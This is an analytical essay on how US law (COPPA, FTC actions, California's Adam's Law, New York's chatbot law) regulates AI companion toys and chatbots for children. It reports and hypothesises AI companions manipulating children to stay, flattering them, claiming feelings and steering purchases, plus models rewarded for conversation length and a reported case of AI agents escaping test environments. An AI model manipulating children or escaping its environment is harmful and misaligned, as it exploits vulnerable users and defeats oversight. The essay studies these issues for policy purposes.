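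The amendments took effect on 23 June 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them. They were the first major update since 2013, according to Jones Day's *FTC Finalizes Amendments to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act Rule*. The most important change for companion agents is that a parent can now let a company collect and use a child's information through a toy without letting it share that information with third parties. The company needs separate consent to share it unless sharing is integral to the service. For example, targeted advertising by an outside company now requires a parent to opt in.

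### One recording, from microphone to deletion

Suppose a six-year-old squeezes a plush rabbit's paw and says, "I'm scared of the dark. Tell me a story."

An audio file of a child's voice is personal information, so the rabbit's operator normally needs her parent's consent before recording her. The rule makes an exception if the operator uses the recording only to answer the child's request, shares it with nobody, deletes it immediately afterwards and collects no other personal information with it. The exception grew out of the *Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding the Applicability of the COPPA Rule* (2017), in which the FTC promised not to pursue companies over certain voice recordings made without prior consent.

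This works for a toy that keeps no record of what a child says, but the operator of a companion with persistent memory will want to store the girl's fear under her account or the rabbit's serial number, so that the rabbit can ask tomorrow whether she slept well. Information about a child becomes personal information once the operator combines it with such an identifier, and the operator then needs a parent's consent. The exception also requires a public privacy notice, so FoloToy could not have relied on it if Kumma had no privacy terms, as PIRG's search suggested.

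Under COPPA, an operator can't make a game or other activity depend on a child disclosing more personal information than the activity reasonably needs. An AI companion rabbit, for example, can't refuse to finish a story until a girl says which school she goes to. But it can ask her about school, and a trusting child may answer without being made to.

Her recording then goes to a speech-recognition company and a model provider. Under the rule, they are not third parties if they only help the rabbit answer. The operator must still check that both companies can protect the recording and get written assurances that they will. If the model provider also uses the recording for its own purposes, it becomes a third party. When the FTC adopted the amendments, it explained that disclosing a child's information to train AI is not integral to a service, so disclosing the recording for training requires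 the parent's separate consent.

Some toys may learn to tell a girl from her brother by voice. The amended rule does not prohibit voiceprints or facial templates, but it classifies them as personal information, so companies must tell parents about them and get their consent.

The operator has to protect the data it keeps. It needs a written security programme, with a named employee in charge and a review of the risks at least once a year. These reviews should catch failures like Bondu's open console. Parents may ask to see the data the toy has collected, have it deleted and stop further collection, although the company may then end the service.

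Finally, the operator must delete the recording when it is no longer needed for its original purpose, and may not keep it indefinitely. The operator must also publish a policy giving its reasons for keeping children's data and a time for deleting it. The rule sets no maximum number of days, so Curio's 90 days for transcripts and Miko's three years for biometric data could both be lawful if each company can show that it needs the data that long. A company can justify a longer period by stating a purpose that takes longer to fulfil, which somewhat weakens the limit.

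### What a parent's consent can permit

All these duties concern the girl's information, not the rabbit's replies. If she says goodnight and it answers "Wait, I have a secret!", the operator has not broken the COPPA Rule, as long as it collected her words lawfully. The eCFR text does not limit minutes of use, regulate farewells or restrict rewarding a model for keeping a child in conversation.

The consent requirements are also weaker for training inside the company. A parent can refuse to let the toy maker send recordings to another business for AI training. But if the toy maker uses them to train its own reward model, it isn't disclosing them, so the separate consent does not apply and it needs only the general consent to collection and use. "We use conversations to improve our products" could refer to a better speech recogniser or to a toy that has learned to delay bedtime, and few parents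 would think of the second. The FTC could object to wording that vague because the notice must be clear and complete, but a company that described the practice plainly and got consent would meet the requirement.

Limits on retention would not prevent this training either. The hypothetical toy maker with 1,000 active children, each making 60 remarks a day, holds

1,000 × 60 × 90 = 5.4 million remarks

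under a 90-day limit. That is about 87 times as many as it would need for a small effect on Chai's published trend. The toy maker could train its reward model, delete every recording on schedule and continue to use the model. The rule defines deletion as removing personal information from retrievable form. Whether a model that has learned from the recordings still contains any is a harder question, and the definition does not address it.

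The COPPA rule restricts using a child's information to build a profile for behavioural advertising, but it lists contextual advertising among a service's ordinary internal operations. A company could therefore have a toy rabbit advertise a night light while a girl talks about the dark, as long as it used her information for nothing else. Her parent would have consented to the toy's general collection and use of what she says, but not separately to the advertising.

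In 2024 the FTC proposed going further by requiring parental consent before operators could rely on certain exceptions to send children notifications encouraging them to use a service more, but it left this requirement out of the final rule. The proposal would have let parents decide whether their children could receive these notifications, but it would not have regulated what a character says once a conversation has started.

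### Apitor and the missing AI toy case

The clearest recent case against a toy maker involved Apitor, a Chinese company that sells programmable robots for children aged 6 to 14. The FTC alleged that the robots' phone app made Android users turn on location sharing and contained JPush, a software kit from another Chinese business. The kit allegedly sent children's precise locations to its developer, which could use them for any purpose, including advertising. Apitor allegedly neither told parents nor asked for their consent, although its privacy policies claimed that it complied with COPPA.

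A federal court had entered an order settling the case by 30 September 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Stipulated Court Order Resolves Allegations that Chinese Toy Maker Apitor Technology Co* (2025). Apitor must notify parents, check the outside software it uses, and delete data it collected unlawfully unless the parents now consent. The order suspended a $500,000 penalty because the company could not pay. The case shows that the law can hold a foreign toy maker responsible for a supplier's software. It is less effective as a deterrent, because a small company that expects to claim it cannot pay risks little beyond the cost of fixing its violations, unless it lies about its finances.

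At the end of May 2026, Apitor was the only toy maker among the latest entries on the FTC's list of children's privacy matters. The FTC seems not to have brought a case against a toy maker in 2026, despite the exposed data at Bondu and Miko. Investigations often stay confidential, so the lack of a public case does not mean the FTC has cleared either company.

Cases against larger businesses have involved far more money. Disney agreed to pay $10 million over data collected from children who watched its videos on YouTube. In August 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced a $400 million COPPA settlement with TikTok and its affiliates. TikTok was to pay $300 million immediately and the rest when a court entered a further order. The following month a judge refused to approve a settlement that would have cancelled TikTok's earlier agreement with the FTC, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok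 Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reports.

The FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices, which campaigners invoked against Cayla, matters more than COPPA for a companion's behaviour because it applies whether or not a company collects data. The agency accused Sendit, an anonymous messaging app, of sending users messages from fake people and selling subscriptions with false promises to reveal who had sent them. That is quite close to a toy charging for its secret. Cognosphere, a games company, agreed to pay $20 million and to block in-game purchases by children under 16 unless a parent consents, after the FTC accused it of deceiving players about prices and the odds of winning rare prizes. The settlement changed how a product sells things and protected children above COPPA's age limit, but it binds only one company. To use the same power against a rabbit that truthfully says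 it has another story, the FTC would have to show that the design is unfair, because the statement isn't deceptive.

In March 2026, Senators Duckworth and Gillibrand urged the FTC to act against companies that deceptively sell AI toys as "safe" or "academic" (Office of Senator Duckworth, 2026). In their letter, they also question OpenAI's partnership with Mattel, given OpenAI's own age warning (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). A false claim on a box is easier to prove than a hidden engagement target, but this approach would not affect toys whose makers made no such claim.

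### What the FTC has asked chatbot companies

The orders that the FTC sent to seven chatbot companies in September 2025 come closer to addressing chatbots' objectives than anything in the COPPA Rule. The FTC asked about monetising engagement, including through subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, according to DLA Piper. It also asked how the companies turn a user's words into a reply, test for harm before and after release, and enforce their own age limits.

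Good answers to the orders would settle much of what outsiders have had to guess. If a company rewards its model for longer conversations, its answer about how it generates replies would cover that reward, and its revenue figures might show the reason for it. But the commissioners voted 3–0 to issue the orders under a power meant for broad studies without a specific law enforcement purpose. The orders do not accuse anyone of breaking the law or require any company to change its product.

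By early December 2026, more than a year later, the FTC did not appear to have published any findings from them. The public therefore doesn't know whether the companies reported using conversation length as a target, or how fully they answered.

A newer FTC investigation seems to concern other dangers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the agency confirmed the investigation on 30 September 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. The investigation may reveal little about children's conversations with AI companions.

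### The 1978 proposal and the argument about free speech

In 1978 the FTC proposed restricting television advertisements for sugary foods during children's programmes, and considered banning all television advertising to children too young to understand its purpose. The Washington Post's editorial board mocked the agency as a "great national nanny", according to Keith Fentonmiller's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (Techdirt, 2026). Congress then cut back the agency's powers, and a 1980 law still prevents it from basing a similar rule on the claim that advertising to children is unfair.

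The agency's staff recommended dropping the proposal in 1981. They accepted that young children could not judge advertising as adults do, but thought a ban impractical because young children watched many programmes with older people. That problem hardly applies to a talking toy, because its maker sells it for a particular age and may also know the child's birthday.

Fentonmiller brings up the 1978 episode to attack a different proposal, a policy statement about AI systems that answer questions, on which the FTC asked for comments on 1 July 2026. The title of PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) indicates that the concern was alleged political bias. The agency argues that people expect accurate answers from a product sold as helpful, so a developer probably deceives them if it steers the answers towards some other objective without clearly disclosing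 it.

Fentonmiller replies that the Supreme Court regards what the FTC calls steering as editing. He cites *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, which gave video games full First Amendment protection, and *Moody v. NetChoice*, which protected platforms' choices about what to show. He also doubts that disclosure would work. If a company disclosed its chatbot's Catholic outlook and promised that the chatbot would tell the truth, the FTC might still find the disclaimer confusing. He warns that the agency could use the same reasoning to pursue a newspaper that promises accuracy and exercises editorial judgement.

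Those objections are serious when a government agency judges whether an answer about politics or religion is accurate, but weaker when the speaker is a toy rabbit instructed to recommend a partner's film as its own favourite. American courts protect advertising less than other speech, and do not protect misleading advertising at all. Although the FTC did not write its statement with toys in mind, its argument would fit the rabbit fairly well, since few parents expect a storyteller to have a hidden sales target. The remedy would be disclosure, but a six-year-old might not understand a notice that satisfied the FTC.

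A rule against prolonging conversation would be harder to defend in court. A line such as "Wait, I have a secret!" doesn't advertise a product, and a company could argue that it is part of the character's story. The aim of protecting children would not be enough to save such a rule, since in *Brown* the Supreme Court struck down a California law restricting sales of violent games to minors. A rule about design, such as one requiring companies to let a child end a conversation without being pressed to stay, would be more likely to survive than a list of subjects or opinions the character must avoid. Even this is uncertain, because the Setzer case settled before a higher court could decide whether a chatbot's messages are protected speech.

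### Bills in Congress and the states

Congress could regulate companions directly instead of relying on the FTC's older powers. In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would prohibit companies from offering AI companions to minors. A ban avoids the problem of measuring engagement, but its effect would depend heavily on how the law defines a companion. A definition that includes any character that acts as a friend could ban products that patiently help children read, along with those that discourage children from leaving. If the law covered only products sold as companions, a toy maker might avoid the ban by changing its packaging.

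Other federal proposals have aimed to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. An executive order that December called for a federal law that would override conflicting state AI laws but leave child safety protections in place. That exception would cover rules about sales pitches or long conversations only if Congress counted them as child safety protections.

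Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills and warns that a patchwork of state laws would complicate compliance and do little to protect children. She opposes blanket bans and age verification, and favours transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

A single national standard would be cheaper to follow than differing state laws, particularly for a five-person toy company selling the same bear in every state. But a standard modelled on COPPA would replace state rules about a companion's behaviour, such as those in California's Adam's Law, with rules about its data. Parental controls would not necessarily make up for the loss of those state rules, as PIRG's experience with Miko's time limit suggests.

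## California's Adam's Law

Unlike COPPA, California's Adam's Law regulates what a companion says to a child, not just what its operator does with the child's data. It also limits how long the child and the companion can talk. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, along with 12 other bills on children's safety online, according to CalMatters. Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027, so no court has interpreted them yet.

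The law, Senate Bill 1119, is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025. His family's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking their help. Much of the law therefore concerns self-harm and crisis support, but several clauses restrict ways of making money from a child's attachment to a character.

### Which chatbots and which children

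The text of Adam's Law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), takes its definition of a companion chatbot from SB 243, a 2025 California law. The definition covers AI systems with a natural language interface that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), it excludes customer service bots, video game characters and standalone voice-command speakers, under certain conditions.

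Adam's Law classifies a system as a companion chatbot based on what it can do, regardless of how its maker markets it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) notes that ChatGPT and Gemini can therefore qualify. TechNet, a technology trade association, objected that the rules for companions would also apply when a 17-year-old uses a general assistant for school work.

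Adam's Law will matter mainly for apps and websites, because another new law, SB 867, puts a four-year moratorium on chatbot toys for children under 16. A toy maker might argue that Adam's Law does not cover its plush rabbit because the toy is only a speaker, but for now that would not help it sell the toy to children under 16. Adam's Law protects everyone under 18 and has no general exemption for nonprofits.

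An operator must either find out which users are children or give every user the protections required for children. To find out, it relies first on an age signal from the phone or computer. From 2027, parents setting up a device for a child can have it send apps the user's age range (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult). An operator that receives the signal counts as knowing the user's age range even if it ignores the signal. Under this rule, unlike under COPPA, the operator of a general chatbot gains little by not knowing its users' ages. The signal won't identify a teenager who borrows a device set up for an adult.

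### Memory, notifications and two hours a day

By default, the operator must turn off persistent memory and push notifications on a child's account, limit each continuous session to one hour, and limit the child's total time with all of the operator's chatbots to two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, through a linked account.

Unless a parent allows notifications, an app can't message a child who has stopped using it, as Bondu's toy did. The time limits would cut off very long conversations, such as the ones with more than 500 messages that Chai left out of its averages, but they would do much less about ordinary ones. If a child usually talks for 20 minutes, a reward model that lengthened her conversations by 51%, as Chai's best one did, would bring her to about 30 minutes, and the operator could do this every day without reaching either limit. The daily limit also applies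 to each operator separately, so a child who has used up her two hours can open another company's app.

The memory rule is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds. An operator may let them reopen old conversations if it doesn't use those conversations to build a lasting profile. It also appears free to turn memory on by default for them if it has effective safeguards, such as controls that stop the chatbot from returning to subjects the operator considers risky. OpenAI had defended memory in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026), arguing that context from earlier conversations helps ChatGPT recognise worrying patterns and lets teenagers continue long learning projects.

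A June 2026 draft of the bill was stricter about storage. It would have put children's accounts by default into an "ephemeral mode," in which the operator would permanently delete conversations within 48 hours. The final law restricts the use of old conversations in new ones but does not require their deletion, so a company could keep everything a child has told a character. The final law is stricter about notifications, which the June draft barred only during certain hours.

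### What the character may not say

The operator must take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of conduct towards a child. Several concern sexual content, self-harm and medical advice. Those below relate most directly to attachment and spending. The first and last examples are invented. The others are replies that testers recorded or researchers used.

| Conduct to prevent | Example |
|---|---|
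| Asking for gifts, purchases or other spending as necessary to keep the relationship | "I can only stay your friend if you upgrade." |
| Discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often | "No, you're not going." |
| Claiming to be human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion | Miko 3 "would feel very sad if you went away" |
| Encouraging reliance for emotional support | Grem promised a tester that it would always be available |
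| Praise or flattery out of proportion to the context | "You're the cleverest child in the world!" after a simple sum |

Operators must also try to prevent the companion from talking romantically with a child, claiming to understand her because of a special relationship, or advising her on how to hide her use from her parents.

Because the duty is to take reasonable measures, one bad reply does not prove a violation. An operator would have a good defence if it had tested its chatbot's replies to hundreds of goodbyes and fixed the failures. An operator whose app pressed children to stay as often as Character.AI did in the Harvard study would have a much weaker defence.

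The clause on spending covers only purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship", so a character could still announce that a new story pack costs $5. The announcement might count as advertising and need a label, but the law doesn't define advertising, and an operator could argue that telling users about its own features isn't advertising. Nothing on the list clearly covers a reward for logging in every day, like Miko's gems, unless the character tells the child that she needs to come back for it.

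### Advertising and children's data

Section 21813 bars an operator from showing a child cross-context behavioural advertising, which draws on her activity across other companies' sites and apps. It also bars targeting advertisements with personal information about her in a chat. Contextual advertising remains legal if it suits her age. To select it, the operator may use her age, approximate location and device, and information from the session about her "expressed interest in goods or services". The operator may not use any of this to profile her, and must label each advertisement clearly and conspicuously.

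The section also prohibits selling personal information that a chatbot has gathered from a child. The operator may use or share it only as necessary to provide or maintain a product the child has requested, protect safety and security, or meet legal obligations.

These limits on use may affect a companion's objective more than anything in the list of conduct. A company would have to show that training a reward model on children's chats, to predict which replies keep them talking, was necessary to provide or maintain the product. That would be hard, since the chatbot can answer a child without such a model. COPPA, by contrast, allows this training once a parent has given general consent. The company could argue that improving a product is part of maintaining it. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, had asked for an outright ban on training with children's conversations.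 Even under a strict reading, the company could train the reward model on adults' chats and use it to choose replies to children.

The law's ban on dark patterns is similarly narrow, applying only to interfaces for the features and controls the law requires. A company could violate it by burying the parental controls in a menu. The law would cover a manipulative goodbye from a chatbot only if it fell under the list of conduct.

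### From unpredictable rewards to a list of behaviours

California's first attempt, the March 2025 version of Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243, aimed more directly at engagement. It would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a companion from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates". Unpredictable rewards can keep people trying in the hope that the next attempt will bring one, as with a slot machine. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics supported the rule because such rewards can lead to compulsive use.

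The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought the rule would violate the First Amendment. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the foundation doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify restricting chatbots for all users, including adults. SB 243 became law that October without the rule. For users known to be minors, the law still required a notice that they were talking to AI, a reminder at least every three hours to take a break, and measures against sexually explicit material.

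The Legislature had also passed AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have kept children from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm or violence, according to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025). Newsom vetoed it, warning that it might unintentionally ban the products for minors altogether. His concern was reasonable, because it is very hard to show that a model that composes its own replies could never produce a particular one. Adam's Law covers much of the same behaviour as AB 1064 but requires only reasonable measures against it.

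In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, merged two competing proposals into one ballot measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The measure would have prohibited advertising targeted at children and manipulation through emotional dependency, according to Common Sense Media (2026). Other child safety groups objected to the measure and to OpenAI's role in writing it, and the sponsors put it on hold. SB 1119 and a parallel Assembly bill built on the measure's framework.

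| Text | Rule on engagement | Advertising in a child's chat |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243, March 2025 | No unpredictable rewards or encouragement to use the chatbot more | No rule |
| SB 243, as signed | Break reminders for known minors | No rule |
| SB 1119, June 2026 | No "excessively sycophantic" replies | No product advertising |
| SB 1119, as signed | A list of behaviours, including disproportionate flattery | Contextual advertising allowed with a label |

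The June text defined sycophantic replies as ones that validate a user's preferences or desires for "the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". They counted as excessive only if they were also likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy or choice. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies called the definition subjective. They asked instead for a ban on specific, identifiable conduct, and largely got one for flattery.

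The change on advertising is harder to reconcile with the reasoning behind the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee had argued in April that an advertisement in a chatbot conversation is more likely to feel like a friend's recommendation, and compared it to learning that your best friend was paid to suggest a restaurant. A label discloses the payment to the child, but in experiments labels have done little to reduce a chatbot's influence on adults.

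### Outputs instead of objectives

The main advantage of regulating outputs is that outsiders can see them. A parent can save a screenshot in which a character says it will be lonely, and a prosecutor can use it without access to the company's reward model. The operator would have the same duty to prevent that reply whether it came from training on conversation length, a sentimental system prompt or a character that another user wrote.

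Enforcing a rule about purpose requires evidence from inside the company. The "effect" part of the June definition would have made enforcement easier, since an A/B test showing that more validation brought users back could have been enough. But the operator would usually have the results of such a test, and it would have had a reason not to run one.

The final wording also covers less of what researchers mean by sycophancy. If a 15-year-old says that all her friends secretly hate her and the chatbot agrees, it has validated a harmful belief without praising her. The June definition could have covered this reply if it was meant to prolong the conversation or did prolong it, but the final clause on flattery probably does not cover it.

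More importantly, the law does not restrict what operators train their models to maximise. An operator may still reward its model for every extra minute of use, as long as it takes reasonable measures against the listed behaviours. Training will then favour any unlisted behaviour that holds children's attention. Similarly, when Williams and colleagues filtered harmful conversations out of their booking chatbot's training, it switched to a different manipulative tactic.

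The Harvard goodbye experiments suggest which tactics companies could keep using. The list clearly covers telling a child that she can't leave, which companies already had reason to avoid because it put users off. It less clearly covers hinting at a secret, which was more effective. A companion that says "Wait, I have a secret!" doesn't claim to have feelings or mention leaving. A prosecutor could argue that this discourages the child from taking a break, and the operator could reply that it was the opening of a story.

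A list of forbidden replies is not necessarily safer in court either. Courts normally apply the strictest First Amendment review to a law if officials must examine a message to decide whether it is illegal, as they would with a claim of emotion or excessive praise. The Assembly committee's staff argue that the state can stop an AI that is operating on its own. They cite a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that technology may weaken the link between an AI's output and a person's protected expression. No authoritative ruling has settled the question. A limit on using minutes of conversation as a training reward might be easier to defend, since it would regulate engineering before any message exists. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation treated the 2025 engagement rule as a restriction on speech too.

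The two approaches could work together. The law already requires a documented risk assessment of a chatbot's design before release. If that assessment had to name every engagement measure used to train the model, choose its replies or compare versions, prosecutors would know where to look for tactics the list missed.

### A gift, a football advertisement and a sale of chats

Public prosecutors can sue over any violation of the law. They can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one, without proving that anyone was harmed. Among them, only the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction. A child, or a parent on the child's behalf, can sue only over actual harm from breaches of certain duties: crisis support, safeguards such as usage reminders, default settings, AI notices and the list of conduct. A claim for financial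 harm must exceed $1,000 per child, and a claim for emotional harm requires serious emotional distress.

Suppose first that a character tells a 12-year-old that they can stay friends only if she buys it a $5 crown. The clause on spending to keep a relationship would apply, and prosecutors could sue if the operator hadn't taken reasonable measures to prevent the request. If 10,000 children each bought a crown, the operator would collect $50,000 and face penalties of up to $50 million for negligence. The girl herself could sue only if she had bought at least 201 crowns, for a total of $1,005, or if the request had caused her serious emotional distress.

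In the second case, a 14-year-old chats about last night's football match and then sees a labelled advertisement for boots. If he said he needed new boots, the advertisement would be legal, provided that it suits his age and the operator doesn't add his interest to a profile. Its legality is less certain if he only described a goal. The law lets the operator use his expressed interest in "goods or services", and an interest in a match isn't obviously an interest in either. A prosecutor could argue that the operator used other personal information to target him.

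Leaving off the label would break section 21813. Children can't sue over that section directly, but the list of conduct includes in-chat advertising that does not comply with it. The boy could therefore sue if the operator had failed to take reasonable measures and he had suffered enough harm, though a pair of boots is unlikely to cost him more than $1,000. He could not sue this way if he had explicitly asked which boots to buy, because the clause does not apply to recommendations a user requests. Prosecutors might still argue that a paid recommendation was advertising and needed a label.

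The third operator sells its records of children's chats to a data broker. Section 21813 prohibits the sale if the records contain children's personal information, and the Attorney General could ask a court to stop it. If the sale affected 50,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $250 million for negligence or $750 million if the sale was intentional. The children could not sue under Adam's Law, however much the sale harmed them, because the ban on selling data isn't among the provisions they can enforce. The law also bars private claims under California's Unfair Competition Law for violations of Adam's Law, but it leaves remedies under other laws in place.

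The law doesn't define "sell", so if a company sells its whole business, a court would have to decide whether handing chats to the new owner along with the app counts as selling them. The section won't apply to Character.AI's sale if that closes before July 2027, because it won't yet be in effect.

### Audits, and who is exempt

Large operators must also pay for independent audits of their compliance. The first is due by 1 January 2029, or before the chatbot's public release if that is later, and further audits follow every two years. An operator also needs an extra audit before releasing a major update if its own assessment shows that the update is riskier for children.

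Until 2032, operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year are exempt from the audits, though not from the law's other duties. The exemption addresses a complaint by the American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, that audits would cost small companies disproportionately. But companies that specialise in companions tend to be small. Chai, with annual revenue of $100 million, would be exempt, while Meta and Google would need audits.

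The auditor must have access to all documentation reasonably necessary for the work. This could include reward signals and system prompts, but the law doesn't name them, and an operator may argue that an auditor checking for forbidden replies doesn't need to know how the model was trained. The law has two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on whether a separate law on registering AI auditors passed. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that it did. Under the version that should now take effect, the operator sends the Attorney General a summary of the audit report and publishes a shorter summary. The Attorney General can obtain the full report for cause, with trade secrets redacted. The June draft would have sent every report to the Attorney General and given qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data.

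### Six months between two laws

Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special duties towards minors, apparently before their replacements begin. The deletion has no start date of its own, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, like most California laws signed in 2026. The new defaults, notices and list of conduct start on 1 July. For the 181 days between, neither law would require an operator to give known minors a break reminder every three hours, or to take measures against sexually explicit material.

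Some protection would continue. SB 243 still requires operators to have a protocol on suicide and self-harm for all users, and to give a notice if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. Operators may also keep their existing reminders, since they will need something similar by July.

The gap looks like an accident. TechNet had complained that the two laws would set different standards for the same notices and much of the same sexual content. Deleting the older duties removes that conflict, but the drafters seem not to have matched the date the old duties end with the date the new ones start. A short amendment could restore the old duties until then, if it took effect immediately.

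### Support, with different reservations

The bill passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. Adam Raine's parents called it "a serious and much needed step forward".

OpenAI's support was a change from the year before. After Newsom vetoed AB 1064, the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *OpenAI Announces "Erotica" for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025) accused the company of choosing "usage-maxxing" over safety. In its letter to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), OpenAI backed age checks, audits, parental tools and limits on targeted advertising. The advertising limits would require little change, because OpenAI already keeps advertisements away from accounts it identifies as belonging to minors. OpenAI did not mention the one-hour and two-hour limits in the letter,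 and said it looked forward to later opportunities to "improve key provisions". Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids' AI Chatbot Safety* reports that OpenAI's chief executive tried to speak with the governor about the legislation shortly before it passed.

Common Sense Media supported the bill too. The year before, its founder had been "disappointed that the tech lobby has killed" stronger protections (Contra Costa News, 2025).

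The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition that opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. In its letter, *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), the coalition welcomed the general approach of letting children use AI with added protection. But it argued that operators couldn't tell where ordinary friendly conversation ended and discouraging a break began. It also objected to punitive damages and to the breadth of the data restrictions, which would have covered any information about a child, whatever its source. The final law has no punitive damages and restricts only information gathered through the chatbot, but it doesn't make the line between friendliness and pressure any clearer.

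Children's groups and a teachers' union wanted the law to go further. Children Now supported the bill but urged lawmakers to strengthen it. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego opposed it in April, but by July was offering to support it if it was amended. The Institute and another group, Parent Collective, said a bill that New York's legislature had recently passed was a better model. The teachers' union, CFT, asked for a clear ban on programming companions to simulate intimacy, affection or friendship with children. The final law does not go that far. A character may not claim to have feelings or to understand a child through a special bond, but it can still introduce itself as the child's friend.

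## New York's chatbot law and the bans on AI toys

New York's chatbot law is stricter than California's about claims of friendship. The law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, prohibits a chatbot from telling a child that it is her friend. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. On 24 November Hochul also signed a five-year ban on the sale of AI companion toys. California had passed a similar ban in September, so two of the four most populous American states will soon have one.

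### Every user is a child until checked

The October law, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), applies to any generative AI system that people talk or write to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". This includes general chatbots such as ChatGPT as well as companions such as a talking bear. Elinor would not be covered, because all her replies are prerecorded. The law exempts companies' internal systems. It also exempts customer service bots and tools for research or technical assistance, provided that they cannot discuss anything else.

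An operator may offer the features on the law's list only if it has used an acceptable method to establish that the user is not a minor. This applies even to an operator that never asks users their age, although the law defines a "covered minor" as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18. The law firm Fox Rothschild concludes that the requirement effectively shifts the burden towards checking ages. Operators may accept a user's word only when she says she is a minor, so a 15-year-old who enters an adult's date of birth should still get the children's version.

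Operators must offer more than one way to prove age, including one that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. They may not use information collected to check age, such as a selfie, for any other purpose, including advertising. They must delete it immediately unless another law requires them to keep it.

### The barred features

The law bars 12 features. Four concern self-harm and drugs, secrecy and isolation, sexual content, and engagement that overrides safety rules. The others mostly concern the relationship between the chatbot and the child. The table pairs five of these with the commercial uses they would block. Those uses are inferred from incentives and do not describe any company's conduct.

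| What the chatbot may not do | What a company could have used it for |
|---|---|
| Suggest that it is alive or has human emotions | Saying it will be lonely, so that the child stays or her parent renews |
| Claim a personal or professional relationship, or a role of authority | Presenting a purchase as a favour to a friend |
| Offer personal opinions or make emotional appeals | Calling a partner's film its favourite |
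| Ask unprompted questions about the child's emotions | Drawing out worries that lengthen the conversation |
| Use personal matters from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours ago | Matching a sales pitch to something she confided last week |

None of the 12 features mentions a purchase, a subscription or an advertisement. The list still makes it harder for a companion to sell a child anything, because its influence depends on her believing that it likes her, needs her or has tastes of its own. A prosecutor also wouldn't have to prove that money was the motive. Cayla's lines about Disney left regulators wondering whether there had been a contract. If a generative doll told a New York child that its favourite film was *The Little Mermaid*, it would be offering a personal opinion, and the list covers those whether or not anyone has paid for them.

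The sponsors did have commercial pressure in mind. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users put them aside, so that the users feel guilty and stay longer. But the only clause that mentions engagement is weak, because it bars outputs that optimise engagement only if they override the chatbot's "safety guardrails", and the operator writes those guardrails. A company with no guardrail about goodbyes could argue that its engagement target had not overridden any.

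A chatbot can sell to people without first building a relationship with them. The one in the Kindle experiment sold sponsored books to people who had used it for only a few minutes. New York's law would bar it from flattering a child or calling a book its favourite, but not from describing unsponsored books less enthusiastically. A toy saying "Wait, I have a secret!" doesn't clearly match any feature on the law's list. The Attorney General can add features by regulation if they simulate companionship or deceive minors, and announcing a secret the toy doesn't have might qualify.

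The memory rule is also narrower than Hochul suggested. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Hochul said at the signing that chatbots could no longer keep sensitive information about a minor's health. The law's text limits the use of such information during a conversation but does not require the company to delete it. It also does not clearly stop the company from using old chats to choose advertisements on another service.

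### Friendly or forbidden?

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection, found several of the categories broad or undefined. She asked where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). California's Chamber of Commerce had made a similar complaint about Adam's Law, but New York's wording is stricter. Brinsa relays two of the Forum's examples. A chatbot that tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that" may be encouraging her or breaking the rule on flattery. If a child mentions a peanut allergy on Monday and asks about a chocolate bar with peanuts on Tuesday, the chatbot may not be allowed to use Monday's message to warn her.

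I think the allergy example is the best argument for amending the law. An exception for warnings about a child's health would do little harm and wouldn't help a company sell her anything.

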